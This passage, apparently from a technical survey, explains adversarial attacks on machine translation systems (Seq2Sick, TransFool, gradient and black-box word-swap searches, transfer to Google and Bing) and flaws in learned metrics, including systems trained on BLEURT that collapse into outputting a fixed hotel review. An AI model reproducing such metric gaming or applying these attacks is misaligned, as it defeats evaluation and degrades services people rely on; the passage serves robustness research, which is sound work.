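$$\text{perplexity}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 corresponds to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at every step, and lower values indicate more ordinary text. In the same English-French test, the average perplexity under the language model GPT-2 was 175 for Seq2Sick's sentences, 182 for TransFool's and 390 for the neighbour replacements. Seq2Sick, which produced the sentence about Games comments, was therefore the most fluent of the three by this measure.

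The comparison may also favour TransFool, because its search minimises the loss of a language model with GPT-2's design. A fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning, and a language model may assign "lost the election" as high a probability as "won the election".

Because of these problems, Sadrizadeh and colleagues also asked people to judge fluency, meaning and translation quality. The raters preferred TransFool's sentences to those of the two older attacks. They rated the system's translations of TransFool's sentences as less accurate than the references. These ratings are better evidence of real damage than a fall in BLEU.

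### Metrics that learn from human ratings

BLEU gives every word the same weight and can't detect paraphrases. BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, are neural networks built on pre-trained language models and trained to predict human ratings of translations. BLEURT compares the output with the reference, and COMET also uses the source sentence. Related versions, called quality estimation models, score a translation using only the source and the output.

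These metrics can change the results considerably. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues used BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, to guide TransFool and measure its effect, average translation quality fell from 0.73 to 0.32. But the similarity between the original and changed English sentences was only 0.64 by BLEURT-20, compared with 0.85 by the sentence encoder.

They also used it for a round trip from English to French and back. The original sentences had an average similarity of 0.81 to their reconstructions, and the attacked sentences had 0.73 to theirs. Similarity thus fell by about a tenth, while BLEU against the old references had fallen by more than half. The gap suggests that a good part of the loss in BLEU came from translations that changed because the source had changed, although the two metrics have different scales and the backward system may have repaired some errors.

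### Bad translations with high scores

Learned metrics have weaknesses that BLEU lacks. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, looked for them by training translation systems to maximize their scores on a chosen metric. For each source sentence, the system produced several candidate translations, and training made the best-scoring ones more probable. If a metric gives high scores to something other than good translation, a system trained this way is likely to produce it.

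When the English-German system was trained to maximize BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. It had learned to output a clumsy German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff, regardless of the source text. Two nearly identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. The review's BLEURT score was 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

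Yan and colleagues trace this to the training data. The standard English-German collection contains many hotel reviews, and BLEURT was trained partly on artificial examples based on such data. They found a similar flaw in BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text. Using it as the training objective for German-to-English translation led to output that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. COMET was much more robust. Training with it raised the COMET score by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, but the translations did not collapse.

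Metrics that work without a reference have further gaps. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested two newer metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, on an English sentence about gymnastics that was to be translated into Chinese. xCOMET gave a Korean translation 97.90 out of 100. MetricX, which runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), gave the Korean translation −2.36, an English paraphrase −3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented clause −2.05. Language models trained on such scores sometimes just repeated the source.

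Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward. One matches words between the source and the output to detect missing and invented content. The other identifies the output language and gives the lowest score if it is wrong. They also use the language check when they evaluate finished systems.

These flaws matter for attacks because an altered sentence can make a system copy its input, switch languages or produce fluent text about something else. In such cases, a learned metric might show little or no damage, whereas BLEU would usually fall close to zero.

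Researchers now test metrics directly on these failures. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) collects very poor translations, empty outputs and text in the wrong language, mainly for Japanese and Chinese. In 2026, WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, invited "Breakers" to submit difficult test sets, which everyone entering a metric must score.

### Small changes with large penalties

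A learned metric can also exaggerate damage. In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) searched for fluent changes to English translations of German text that would lower BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET by more than one standard deviation. BERTScore compares texts using a language model's embeddings and isn't trained on human ratings.

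One translation read "I don't have an oven, just a large pot." Replacing "pot" with "casserole" lowered its COMET score by 2.44 standard deviations and its human rating by 0.95. Huang and Baldwin collected human ratings for 36 combinations of metric, test year and attack, and in 25 of them the metric's score fell significantly more than the human rating.

Some of this difference is expected, because only changes that caused a large drop in the metric were kept. The result doesn't show that the metrics usually overreact, but such cases were easy to find. The most effective search found one for at least 98% of the translations when the target was BERTScore or BLEURT. For COMET, deleting words worked best and found one for about half.

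An attacker who searches for source sentences with low-scoring translations will find some with bad translations and others with acceptable translations that the metric underrates. The metric that guides an attack therefore shouldn't be the only one used to measure its success.

A recent attack shows how much this can matter. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite English sentences so that they become harder to translate. They measured difficulty in two ways. The first was to translate the sentence and score the result with CometKiwi, a quality estimation model from the COMET family. The second was Sentinel, a model that predicts difficulty from the source sentence alone. Lower scores mean harder text on both:

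| | Sentinel | CometKiwi, average of two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT 2025 sentences | −1.56 | 0.63 |
| Rewriter before training | −1.62 | 0.64 |
| Rewriter trained on Sentinel | −2.01 | 0.66 |
| Rewriter trained on CometKiwi | −1.95 | 0.48 |

Training on Sentinel produced text that Sentinel scored as harder, but the translations scored slightly better. Training on CometKiwi raised the difficulty score and lowered the translation score. This result could reflect a weakness in CometKiwi, since it was both the training goal and the test, but human raters also found the translations clearly worse. They judged translations into German, while all the training had used Italian.

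After too many training steps, the rewriter also learned a shortcut, repeating a few phrases that reliably lowered the score. The pair "high high" occurred 1,965 times in one version's output, while the most common word pair in the original text occurred 29 times. Zogaj and colleagues therefore chose a version of the model from before this collapse.

As in the round-trip tests, each new sentence is compared with its own translation, so it may differ in meaning from the original sentence. Zogaj and colleagues penalise a rewrite only if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is below 0.70, mainly to prevent degenerate text. The fall from 0.63 to 0.48 therefore measures how hard the new sentences are to translate, not how the systems react to a change that preserves meaning.

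### Quality lost as noise rises

In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) measure translation quality at a range of noise levels, whereas a single attack tests only one. They corrupt between 10% and 100% of the words in a test set with one kind of typing error, such as swapping letters or hitting a neighbouring key, and calculate COMET at each level. COMET receives the clean source sentence, so the typing errors can't affect the score directly.

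They then fit a straight line through the losses. If p is the share of corrupted words, the COMET-slope is the number β that best fits

$$\text{COMET}(p)-\text{COMET}(0)\approx\beta p$$

With COMET on a scale from 0 to 100, a slope of −20 means the system would lose about 20 points if every word had an error, and about 2 points if one word in ten did. A slope near zero indicates a robust system. Because the errors are random, no search can exploit the metric's weak spots. The slope also makes it easy to compare two systems with different scores on clean text.

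The straight line is a simplification, because systems that degrade differently can have the same slope. Suppose there are measurements at every tenth from 10% to 100% of words corrupted. A system that loses 2 points at each step has a slope of −20. A system that loses nothing until half the words are corrupted, and then 3.5 points at each further step, also has a least-squares slope of about −20. The second system is much better for most practical purposes, since few people misspell more than half their words.

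High noise levels also have the most influence on the fit, and they produce the kind of broken output that learned metrics score least reliably. COMET-slope summarizes a stress test well, but it is less informative about performance on ordinary messy text.

### Test sets with natural noise

To measure how well systems translate ordinary messy text, researchers have long relied on MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations that Paul Michel and Graham Neubig published in 2018. WMT held robustness tasks in 2019 and 2020, the first of which built on MTNT. Only about 2% of the English words in MTNT's English-French part are misspelled. The posts are also full of slang and informal grammar, and there is no cleaned version to compare them with, so a low score may have little to do with spelling. When Peters and Martins ran automatic spelling correction on the posts before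 translation, every system they tested did worse.

One group of researchers looked for a collection that had noisy text, a cleaned version and a reference translation, but found none. They instead used MultiLexNorm, which pairs social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with versions that people corrected by hand. Between 7% and 9% of the words in the English, German and Spanish parts they used are non-standard. Because MultiLexNorm has no reference translations, they compared a system's translations of the two versions.

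One of their measures, faux-BLEU, treats the translation of the clean version as the reference for the translation of the noisy one. This rewards consistency, and a system that translates both versions equally badly gets full marks. Another measure uses a quality estimation model, QE. With c for the clean source, and with f(c) and f(n) for the translations of the clean and noisy versions,

$$\Delta\text{QE}=\text{QE}(c,f(c))-\text{QE}(c,f(n))$$

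A value near zero means that the noise did little harm. The two measures can rank systems differently. From German to English, the small system OPUS had a slightly better faux-BLEU than the language model Tower (75.4 against 74.6), but noise lowered its estimated quality almost twice as much (4.04 against 2.18). Tower probably reworded its translations more often without making them worse.

Even with a reference, it can be unclear how informal text should be translated. A translator can render "sooo good" as the standard phrase or stretch a word in the target language in the same way. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, examined the instructions that translators received for four collections of user-generated text. They identified twelve kinds of non-standard language and five ways of handling them: normalise, copy, transfer, omit or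 censor. A system that normalises can lose points against a reference that transfers, although both translations are reasonable. A purely stylistic difference would then look like a lack of robustness.

*Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) addresses part of this problem by scoring slang separately. The benchmark contains real posts and comments from a Chinese platform, with translations by bilingual experts. For each slang expression, GPT-5 suggested alternatives to the expert's translation, and human annotators removed the invalid ones. The system gets a point if its output approximately matches any accepted version. A good translation missing from the list still counts as an error, and the slang score ignores mistakes in the rest of the sentence.

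## Replacing words with their nearest neighbours in embedding space

Letter swaps leave misspelled words that a reader or a spelling checker can spot. An attacker can avoid this by replacing whole words, but then needs replacements that keep the meaning of the sentence. Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups chose replacements whose embeddings were close to the original word's, assuming that tokens with nearby embeddings have similar meanings.

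### The candidate set

Zou and colleagues give each token in the victim model's vocabulary a candidate set with two limits. A candidate must be one of the K nearest tokens, where K is 12, and it must lie within a radius ε. The radius is the same for every token. It equals the average distance between a token and its K nearest neighbours, taken over the whole vocabulary V. With e for an embedding and N(v) for the K nearest neighbours of token v,

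$$\epsilon=\frac{1}{K\,|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\ \sum_{u\in N(v)}\|e_u-e_v\|$$

$$C(v)=\{\,u\in N(v)\ :\ \|e_u-e_v\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

A token can have up to twelve candidates, but it may have only a few if it lies in a sparse part of the space. If no token lies within the radius, the candidate set contains only the "unknown" token.

A toy vocabulary of six tokens shows how this works. Each embedding has two numbers, and K is 2:

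| Token | Embedding | Two nearest tokens, with distances | Candidate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (0, 0) | warm 1, cold 1 | warm, cold |
| cold | (0, 1) | hot 1, warm 1.41 | hot, warm |
| warm | (1, 0) | hot 1, cold 1.41 | hot, cold |
| Monday | (5, 0) | Tuesday 1, warm 4 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | (5, 1) | Monday 1, Jerusalem 4 | Monday |
| Jerusalem | (5, 5) | Tuesday 4, Monday 5 | unknown token |

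The twelve distances add up to 25.83, so their mean, ε, is 2.15. This radius excludes "warm" as a replacement for "Monday", because the two are 4 apart, and it excludes both neighbours of "Jerusalem". If the rule took the two nearest tokens instead, it would offer "Tuesday" as a replacement for "Jerusalem". The radius prevents this, but it still allows "cold" to replace "hot". An isolated token also widens the radius for all the others. Without "Jerusalem", ε would be 1.70.

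When the attacker picks the unknown token, Zou and colleagues replace the word with a string that isn't in the victim model's vocabulary. In Chinese they use a homophone. In English they follow a procedure by Michel and colleagues, which swaps neighbouring letters inside the word until the result is no longer in the vocabulary, so "Jerusalem" might become "Jersualem". If the word is too short or the swaps don't work, the procedure repeats the last letter. The candidate sets therefore allow some typing errors as well as word replacements.

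### Choosing a replacement with the gradient

Zou and colleagues trained an agent to decide which tokens to replace. The older method, gradient search, uses the victim model's gradients to pick both the position and the new token. Let wᵢ be the embedding of the i-th source token and ŵ the embedding of a possible replacement. If x′ is the sentence after the replacement, a first-order approximation of the loss is

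$$\mathcal{L}(x')\approx\mathcal{L}(x)+(\hat{w}-w_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L}(x)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every replacement, so the search looks for the position and token that make the second term largest. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same idea to choose letters.

Michel and colleagues use a loss that measures how likely the system is to make a mistake. With y₁, …, yₘ for the tokens of the reference,

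$$\mathcal{L}(x')=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log\bigl(1-P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x')\bigr)$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is wrong, given that all the tokens before it were right. The loss rises most when an attack disturbs tokens to which the system had assigned a probability near 1. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the loss by 2.30, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.59.

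The search takes as little computation as it did for letters, since a single matrix multiplication turns the gradients into scores for every token in the vocabulary at every position. To replace several tokens, Michel and colleagues make the replacements one after another and choose the best one each time, because there are far too many combinations to test them all.

The toy vocabulary shows why the search works better on near tokens. Suppose the sentence contains "hot" and the gradient there is (0.2, 0.5). The estimated rise in loss is 0.2 for "warm", 0.5 for "cold", 1.0 for "Monday", 1.5 for "Tuesday" and 3.5 for "Jerusalem". An unrestricted search would choose "Jerusalem", largely because it is so far away. But the formula ignores the curvature of the loss, and the resulting error grows roughly with the square of the distance. "Jerusalem" is about seven times as far from "hot" as "cold"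 is, so the error could be about fifty times as large. Restricting the search to near neighbours therefore makes the estimates more reliable, and it may also help preserve the sentence's meaning. Michel and colleagues give both reasons.

Gradients seem to be less useful for deciding where to make a change. In *An Empirical Study on Adversarial Attack on NMT*, Zeng and Xiong (2021) attacked an English-Chinese Transformer using three ways of choosing positions and the same method for choosing the new word. Choosing positions at random lowered the system's score to 19.2 BLEU, while favouring tokens with large gradients lowered it only to 22.2.

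Under the formula, a large gradient doesn't produce a large estimate if none of the candidates lies in its direction. If the gradient at "Monday" were (10, 0), the estimate for "Tuesday", its only candidate, would be zero, because the step from "Monday" to "Tuesday" is (0, 1).

The most damaging choice, with a score of 17.4, was to favour source words that receive a lot of attention when the system produces its first output token. A mistake in that token can affect everything that follows. Zeng and Xiong also found that changes near the start of an English sentence harmed translation into both Chinese and Japanese more than changes near the end.

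### Three rules for allowed replacements

Michel and colleagues compared gradient search under three rules. The first allows any word in the vocabulary, the second only the ten nearest neighbours in the victim model's embedding space, and the third only misspellings made by swapping letters. For the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unrestricted search replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building"), the neighbour search with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), and the letter swap with "Puorquoi". The nearest neighbours can include misspellings too. In another sentence, the neighbour search replaced "aussi" (the "this" in "this fast") with "plsu", a typo for "plus" ("more") that was in the vocabulary.

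Each attack made up to three changes per sentence. These are the averages for a French-English Transformer that uses whole words as tokens, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity (chrF) | Relative decrease (chrF) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 73.23 | 24.68 | 97.91 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 77.88 | 18.59 | 96.47 |
| Letter swaps | 87.02 | 21.75 | 108.77 |

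On this scale, an attack succeeds if the sum of source similarity and damage is above 100, and only the letter swaps meet this threshold. Restricting replacements to neighbours raised source similarity by 4.65 points compared with unrestricted replacement, but it reduced damage by 6.09 points, so the sum fell.

The letter swaps benefit from a known weakness of this system, which turns every misspelling outside its 40,000-word vocabulary into the same unknown token and so loses the word entirely. A French-English Transformer with subword tokens can still use the pieces of a misspelled word. On that model, letter swaps caused a relative decrease of 17.85, slightly less than the 18.63 caused by neighbour replacements. The swaps still had the higher sum, 105.84 against 95.17, because they changed fewer characters in the source.

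Neighbour replacements did more damage to Transformers than to recurrent systems. For French-English with whole words, the relative decrease was 18.59 for the Transformer and 15.22 for the recurrent system, and the gap was similar or larger for German and Czech. Michel and colleagues conclude that Transformers seem less robust to small changes in the embeddings, but don't identify the cause. Some of the gap may come from the replacements, because each system has its own embeddings and therefore its own neighbours, so the two didn't receive the same sentences.

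### Moving through embedding space

Gradient search scores real tokens and picks one. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, instead let all the embeddings of a sentence move at once, much as an image attack changes all the pixels. With xᵢ for the original embedding of token i, δᵢ for its shift and W for the set of all token embeddings, their attack minimises

$$L(x+\delta)+\lambda_1\sum_i\|\delta_i\|+\lambda_2\sum_i\min_{w\in W}\|x_i+\delta_i-w\|$$

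The first term is small when the output has the property the attacker wants, such as containing a chosen word. The second term penalises the length of each shift, which keeps most tokens where they are. Squaring the length would barely penalise small shifts, so nearly every word would change. The third term keeps the shifted points close to real tokens.

After each step, the attack also moves every point to the nearest real embedding. Cheng and colleagues first tried finding the best points in continuous space and looking up the nearest tokens only at the end. They tested this simpler method on 100 texts, and it never put the chosen words into a summarization system's output.

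They then tested the full attack on 500 English sentences with an average length of 11.5 words. It could put one chosen word into the German translation every time, changing 1.8 English words on average. To insert three chosen words, it changed 5.3 words, almost half the sentence, and succeeded 69.6% of the time. In some of these successes, the attack added the English equivalent of a chosen German word, so that word was a correct translation. Wu and colleagues later found the same flaw in other targeted attacks. For example, to make "Hund" ("dog") and "sitzt" ("sits") appear, the attack tested here changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air", which contains "dog".

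Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that words with nearby embeddings don't necessarily have similar meanings. As a check, they ran a sentiment classifier on 500 altered news texts and found that the sentiment had changed in only 2.2% of them. This is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved. In one of their examples, "asia 's leaders" became "lynn 's leaders", which changes what the sentence is about but hardly affects its sentiment.

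### TransFool

Sadrizadeh and colleagues also move embeddings and return them to real tokens, but they measure closeness with the embeddings of a language model instead of those of the translation system. Their attack, TransFool, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}}+20\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}}+1.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

The adversarial term is the average log-probability that the victim model gives to the m tokens of the reference, so lowering it makes the correct translation less likely:

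$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x')$$

The similarity term compares the k tokens of the new sentence with those of the original. With vᵢ and v′ᵢ for the language model's embeddings of the old and new token at position i,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v'_i)\bigr)$$

The third term is the average negative log-probability of the new sentence under the language model, which is low for fluent text.

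The weights determine when a change is worthwhile. In a sentence of 25 tokens, replacing one token with another at a cosine distance of 0.5 adds 20 × 0.5 / 25 = 0.4 to the total. If fluency stays the same, the average log-probability of the reference tokens must fall by more than 0.4 to make up for this, so a typical reference token has to lose about a third of its probability.

The language model and the victim model have different embeddings, so Sadrizadeh and colleagues train a layer that converts the victim model's embeddings into the language model's. The attack then repeats these steps:

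1. Compute the gradient of the total loss and shift all the embeddings slightly in the direction that lowers it.
2. Convert each shifted embedding and find the token with the highest cosine similarity. Most positions return to their original token, and a few get a new one.
3. If the resulting sentence is new, translate it and compute its BLEU score. Stop if the score is at most 40% of the original. Otherwise, continue from the embeddings of the new sentence.
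4. If the sentence has come up before, continue from the shifted embeddings, so that several small steps can add up to a change of token.

The attack stops after 500 rounds. Step 4 prevents it from looping, because a single small move usually leads back to the original token.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared TransFool with the neighbour replacement attack by Michel and colleagues and with a version of Seq2Sick that they had adapted to lower translation quality in general. The victims were Marian systems, and an attack counted as successful if it at least halved the BLEU score:

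| Translation from English to | TransFool | Neighbour replacement | Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 69.38% | 36.53% | 27.01% |
| German | 69.49% | 39.22% | 35.60% |
| Chinese | 73.82% | 31.12% | 28.76% |

The comparison favours TransFool because it keeps trying until the score is below the threshold for success, while the neighbour attack makes its replacements without checking the result. TransFool also took 26 seconds, compared with 1.5 for the neighbour attack. But TransFool changed fewer tokens in the French test (14%, compared with 19%), so heavier editing does not explain its better result.

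TransFool's successful examples also stayed closer to the original sentences. In the French test, their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for neighbour replacement and 0.56 for Seq2Sick. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave TransFool's sentences an average of 67.8 for similarity to the original and 66.4 for fluency. Under the rating instructions, that similarity score means the sentences are roughly equivalent but may differ in some details.

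### Searching without gradients

Zhang and colleagues designed a two-stage word-swap search that needs only translations. For each word, they collect ten near neighbours from a language model's embeddings and use a grammar parser to exclude unsuitable ones.

In the first stage, the search tries every candidate at every position and measures how far the round-trip score falls. It keeps the most damaging replacement and repeats the process until it has replaced 20% of the words. In the second stage, it restores some of the original words and looks for better replacements elsewhere. It makes some of these reversals at random so that it doesn't get stuck with a set of changes that no single swap can improve.

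To save time, part of the second stage considers only the five unchanged words that are hardest to predict from their context. Zhang and colleagues measure the difficulty by hiding each word, having the language model predict it, and subtracting the probability of the correct word from 1.

They compared several versions of the search on one Chinese-English test set, where unchanged sentences had a round-trip score of 70.90 BLEU:

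| Search | Fall in round-trip score | Minutes per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in random order, best candidate at each | 48.09 | 0.34 |
| Best position and candidate each time | 65.34 | 2.87 |
| The same, followed by the second stage | 66.03 | 8.23 |
| The same, without the shortcut for choosing positions | 67.10 | 25.47 |

Choosing the positions well made a large difference. The second stage almost tripled the running time and added less than one BLEU point.

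A search like this sends many queries to the victim model. Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared the search by Zhang and colleagues with a version of TransFool for attackers who can't see the victim's gradients. This version takes gradients from a Marian system and uses the victim, mBART50, only to translate finished sentences. For English-to-French translation, TransFool needed 27 queries per sentence and the search needed 1,423. TransFool's running time was 43 seconds, compared with 1,905 seconds for the search. TransFool also succeeded more often (70% against 56%) and changed fewer tokens (17% against 31%).

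The saving in queries depends on having another translation system for the same source language. The success rates also favour TransFool because they are based on BLEU against the original reference, a score TransFool checks during the attack. The search by Zhang and colleagues aims for a low round-trip score instead.

### Attacks on online translators

Attackers can also prepare sentences on one system and submit them to another. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 with Baidu and Bing. They built the altered Chinese sentences using their own Transformer, had the online services translate them into English, and used their own backward system to return the result to Chinese. The round-trip scores were:

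| Sentences | Baidu | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.81 | 38.15 |
| Positions in random order | 19.64 | 17.13 |
| Best position each time | 16.89 | 14.82 |
| With the second stage | 17.30 | 14.68 |

The scores fell by more than half in every case. The quick search with random positions was enough to cause most of the drop, and the second stage didn't consistently help on systems it hadn't optimised the sentences for. Part of the drop may come from the backward system, which Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on the original sentences.

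Two years later, Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked Google Translate from English to French, again using Marian for the gradients. TransFool succeeded on 67.8% of the sentences, neighbour replacement on 37.2% and Seq2Sick on 23.5%. They couldn't include the search by Zhang and colleagues because it needed more queries than Google allowed per day. With gradients from an English-French system, TransFool was just as effective against Google's translation into German, succeeding on 67.4% of the sentences.

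Neighbour replacement lost almost no strength when transferred to other translation systems, which is puzzling because an attack that exploits one system's weaknesses should normally work less well on others. The attack chose its words using Marian's gradients, and it succeeded 36.5% of the time on Marian, 33.7% on mBART50 and 37.2% on Google Translate.

One explanation is that the three systems share the same weaknesses. Another is that many of the altered sentences no longer match the old references, which would lower the score of any system, however well it translates. The second probably explains much of the result, since replacing words with their neighbours often changes the meaning.

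More recent work builds a substitute for the victim model. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) sort a victim's outputs into groups of similar meaning, train a classifier to predict the group, and alter texts to mislead the classifier. They extend this to translation by treating it as classification with an unlimited number of labels. The relative decrease in BLEU was up to 0.64 higher than with earlier attacks, and the relative decrease in chrF was up to 0.62 higher. These gains are very large, since a relative decrease can't exceed 1. Where the gain was 0.64, the earlier attack removed at most 36% of the BLEU score. But neither figure measures how well the altered source kept its meaning.

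### Do near neighbours have the same meaning?

Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, and words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ in only one word. Standard training methods therefore tend to place "hot" and "cold" close together.

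*Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) describes mathematically how the embeddings of antonyms are related. Antonyms belong to a common category, such as temperature, and sharing it makes their embeddings similar. Within that category, their embeddings point in opposite directions. Distances measured across the whole vocabulary can easily hide this contrast, because most other words are much farther away than an antonym is.

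Methods for separating antonyms from synonyms need additional information. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) adds information about contrasting words to the embeddings. Counter-fitting, also from 2016, uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to adjust embeddings that are already trained, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) shows that ordinary embeddings already contain the information needed to tell the two apart, but a model needs labelled pairs to learn how to extract it. An attacker who only measures distances will miss it. The translation attacks described above use distance or cosine similarity without any of these corrections.

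Antonyms are only a small part of the problem. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined words that an attack on a text classifier had replaced in English news. For each word, they took the 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and sorted them with WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words and the synonyms for each sense:

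| Type of neighbour | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used in the sentence | 0.22 |
| Synonym in a different sense | 1.01 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| Different form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Any other word | 27.22 |

Counter-fitting had removed the antonyms, but the 30 nearest neighbours contained an average of only 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, fewer than one in a hundred. Shortening the list to the 12 nearest wouldn't solve this, because those 12 are among the 30 and so can't contain more synonyms.

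Even a real synonym can be wrong for the sentence. WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but "I highly urge it" doesn't make sense in a film review. Chiang and Lee also checked an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet. Of its 26,600 replacements, 75% were synonyms for a different sense of the original word, and only 20% matched the sense used in the sentence.

These figures may understate how many neighbours are usable. WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, and Chiang and Lee didn't have people judge the 27 "other" words. The embeddings also came from general English text, not from a translation system. Still, the share of usable words would have to be many times higher for a typical candidate set to be mostly synonyms.

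An attacker could try to filter out bad candidates by requiring a minimum cosine similarity between the original word and its replacement. Chiang and Lee tested how well this separates suitable synonyms from other replacements, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It worked well for antonyms (0.98), which counter-fitting is designed to separate from synonyms, and for random words (0.90 to 0.92), but much less well for synonyms in the wrong sense (0.63). For different forms of the same word it did worse than chance (0.43), so a stricter limit would tend to remove true synonyms of "recommend" before it removed "recommends".

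Comparing whole sentences didn't help much either. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words of a sentence and measured the similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Even when the replacements were random common words, the similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, and antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Sadrizadeh and colleagues used a version of the same encoder, so these results are another reason to trust the human ratings of TransFool's sentences more than their average similarity of 0.85.

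The choice of embeddings does make some difference. Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran TransFool and the neighbour attack on 1,000 English sentences, once with the language model's embeddings and once with those of the English-French Marian system:

| Attack and embeddings | Success rate | Similarity to the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool, language model | 69.5% | 0.85 | 177 |
| TransFool, translation model | 68.3% | 0.78 | 193 |
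| Neighbour replacement, language model | 32.1% | 0.85 | 247 |
| Neighbour replacement, translation model | 36.7% | 0.82 | 376 |

Both attacks produced sentences that were more fluent and more similar to the originals when they used the language model's embeddings. In the sentence about Oregon's drivers, TransFool with the translation model's embeddings replaced "Oregon" with "Custom", "5,000" with "Disk" and "biggest experiment" with "editions Licensee". The encoder's insensitivity probably understates the difference in similarity. The neighbour attack also succeeded less often with the language model's embeddings, which suggests that some of its earlier successes came from replacements that changed the meaning.

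Better embeddings don't remove the problem, however. In a sentence about devices that track motorists, TransFool changed "devices" to "vehicles", "controversial" to "unjustified" and "outdated" to "clearer". The last two replacements changed the sentence's claim, and the German translation rendered all three correctly. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' search on a sentence about children affected by AIDS, it replaced "AIDS" with "CPR_mannequins", possibly because "aids" can also mean training equipment.

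The candidate sets of Zou and colleagues have the same weakness. For comparison with their agent, they ran gradient search on the same sets. In a Chinese sentence about a French election, the search replaced "president" with "foreign minister" and changed the number of election candidates from 16 to 6. Both replacements were within the radius ε. Zou and colleagues therefore also train a discriminator to detect altered sentences that no longer match their reference translations.

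## An attacker trained by actor-critic reinforcement learning

Gradient search needs a reference for every sentence and carries nothing over from one sentence to the next. Zou and colleagues instead trained an agent, a separate network that learns from many sentences. Once trained, it processes a new sentence in one pass and needs neither a reference nor a translation.

### Reward, return, policy, value and advantage

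In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ and the agent chooses an action aₜ. The environment responds with a number, the reward rₜ, and a new state. The return adds up the rewards from that step onwards and usually gives later ones slightly less weight:

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's policy π assigns each action a probability in each state, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the expected return.

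BLEU counts matching word sequences, so nobody can compute its gradient with respect to a source token. Policy gradient methods get around this because they need only the gradient of the policy. For a single decision,

$$\nabla\sum_a \pi(a)R(a)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the agent can try an action, observe its return, and move its parameters by R(a)∇log π(a). The 1992 REINFORCE algorithm works this way.

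Updates from single tries are noisy. Suppose a policy replaces a token with probability 0.5, set by applying the logistic function to one parameter. Replacing the token brings a return of 4 and leaving it brings 2. The gradient of log π is 0.5 for replacing and −0.5 for leaving, so the two possible updates are 2 and −1. Their average of 0.5 correctly makes replacing more likely, but half the tries move the parameter the wrong way. If the algorithm first subtracts a baseline of 3 from both returns, both updates become 0.5, which removes the noise without changing the average.

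A good baseline is the value of the state, V(s), which is the expected return from that state under the current policy. The return after an action minus this value is the advantage, which shows whether the return was better or worse than expected. Actor-critic methods train two networks together, an actor that is the policy and a critic that predicts the value.

### From training translators to attacking them

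Researchers first used actor-critic learning in translation to improve the systems. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, wanted to correct a mismatch between training and use. A decoder ordinarily learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, but in use it must rely on its own earlier output, so one mistake can lead to others.

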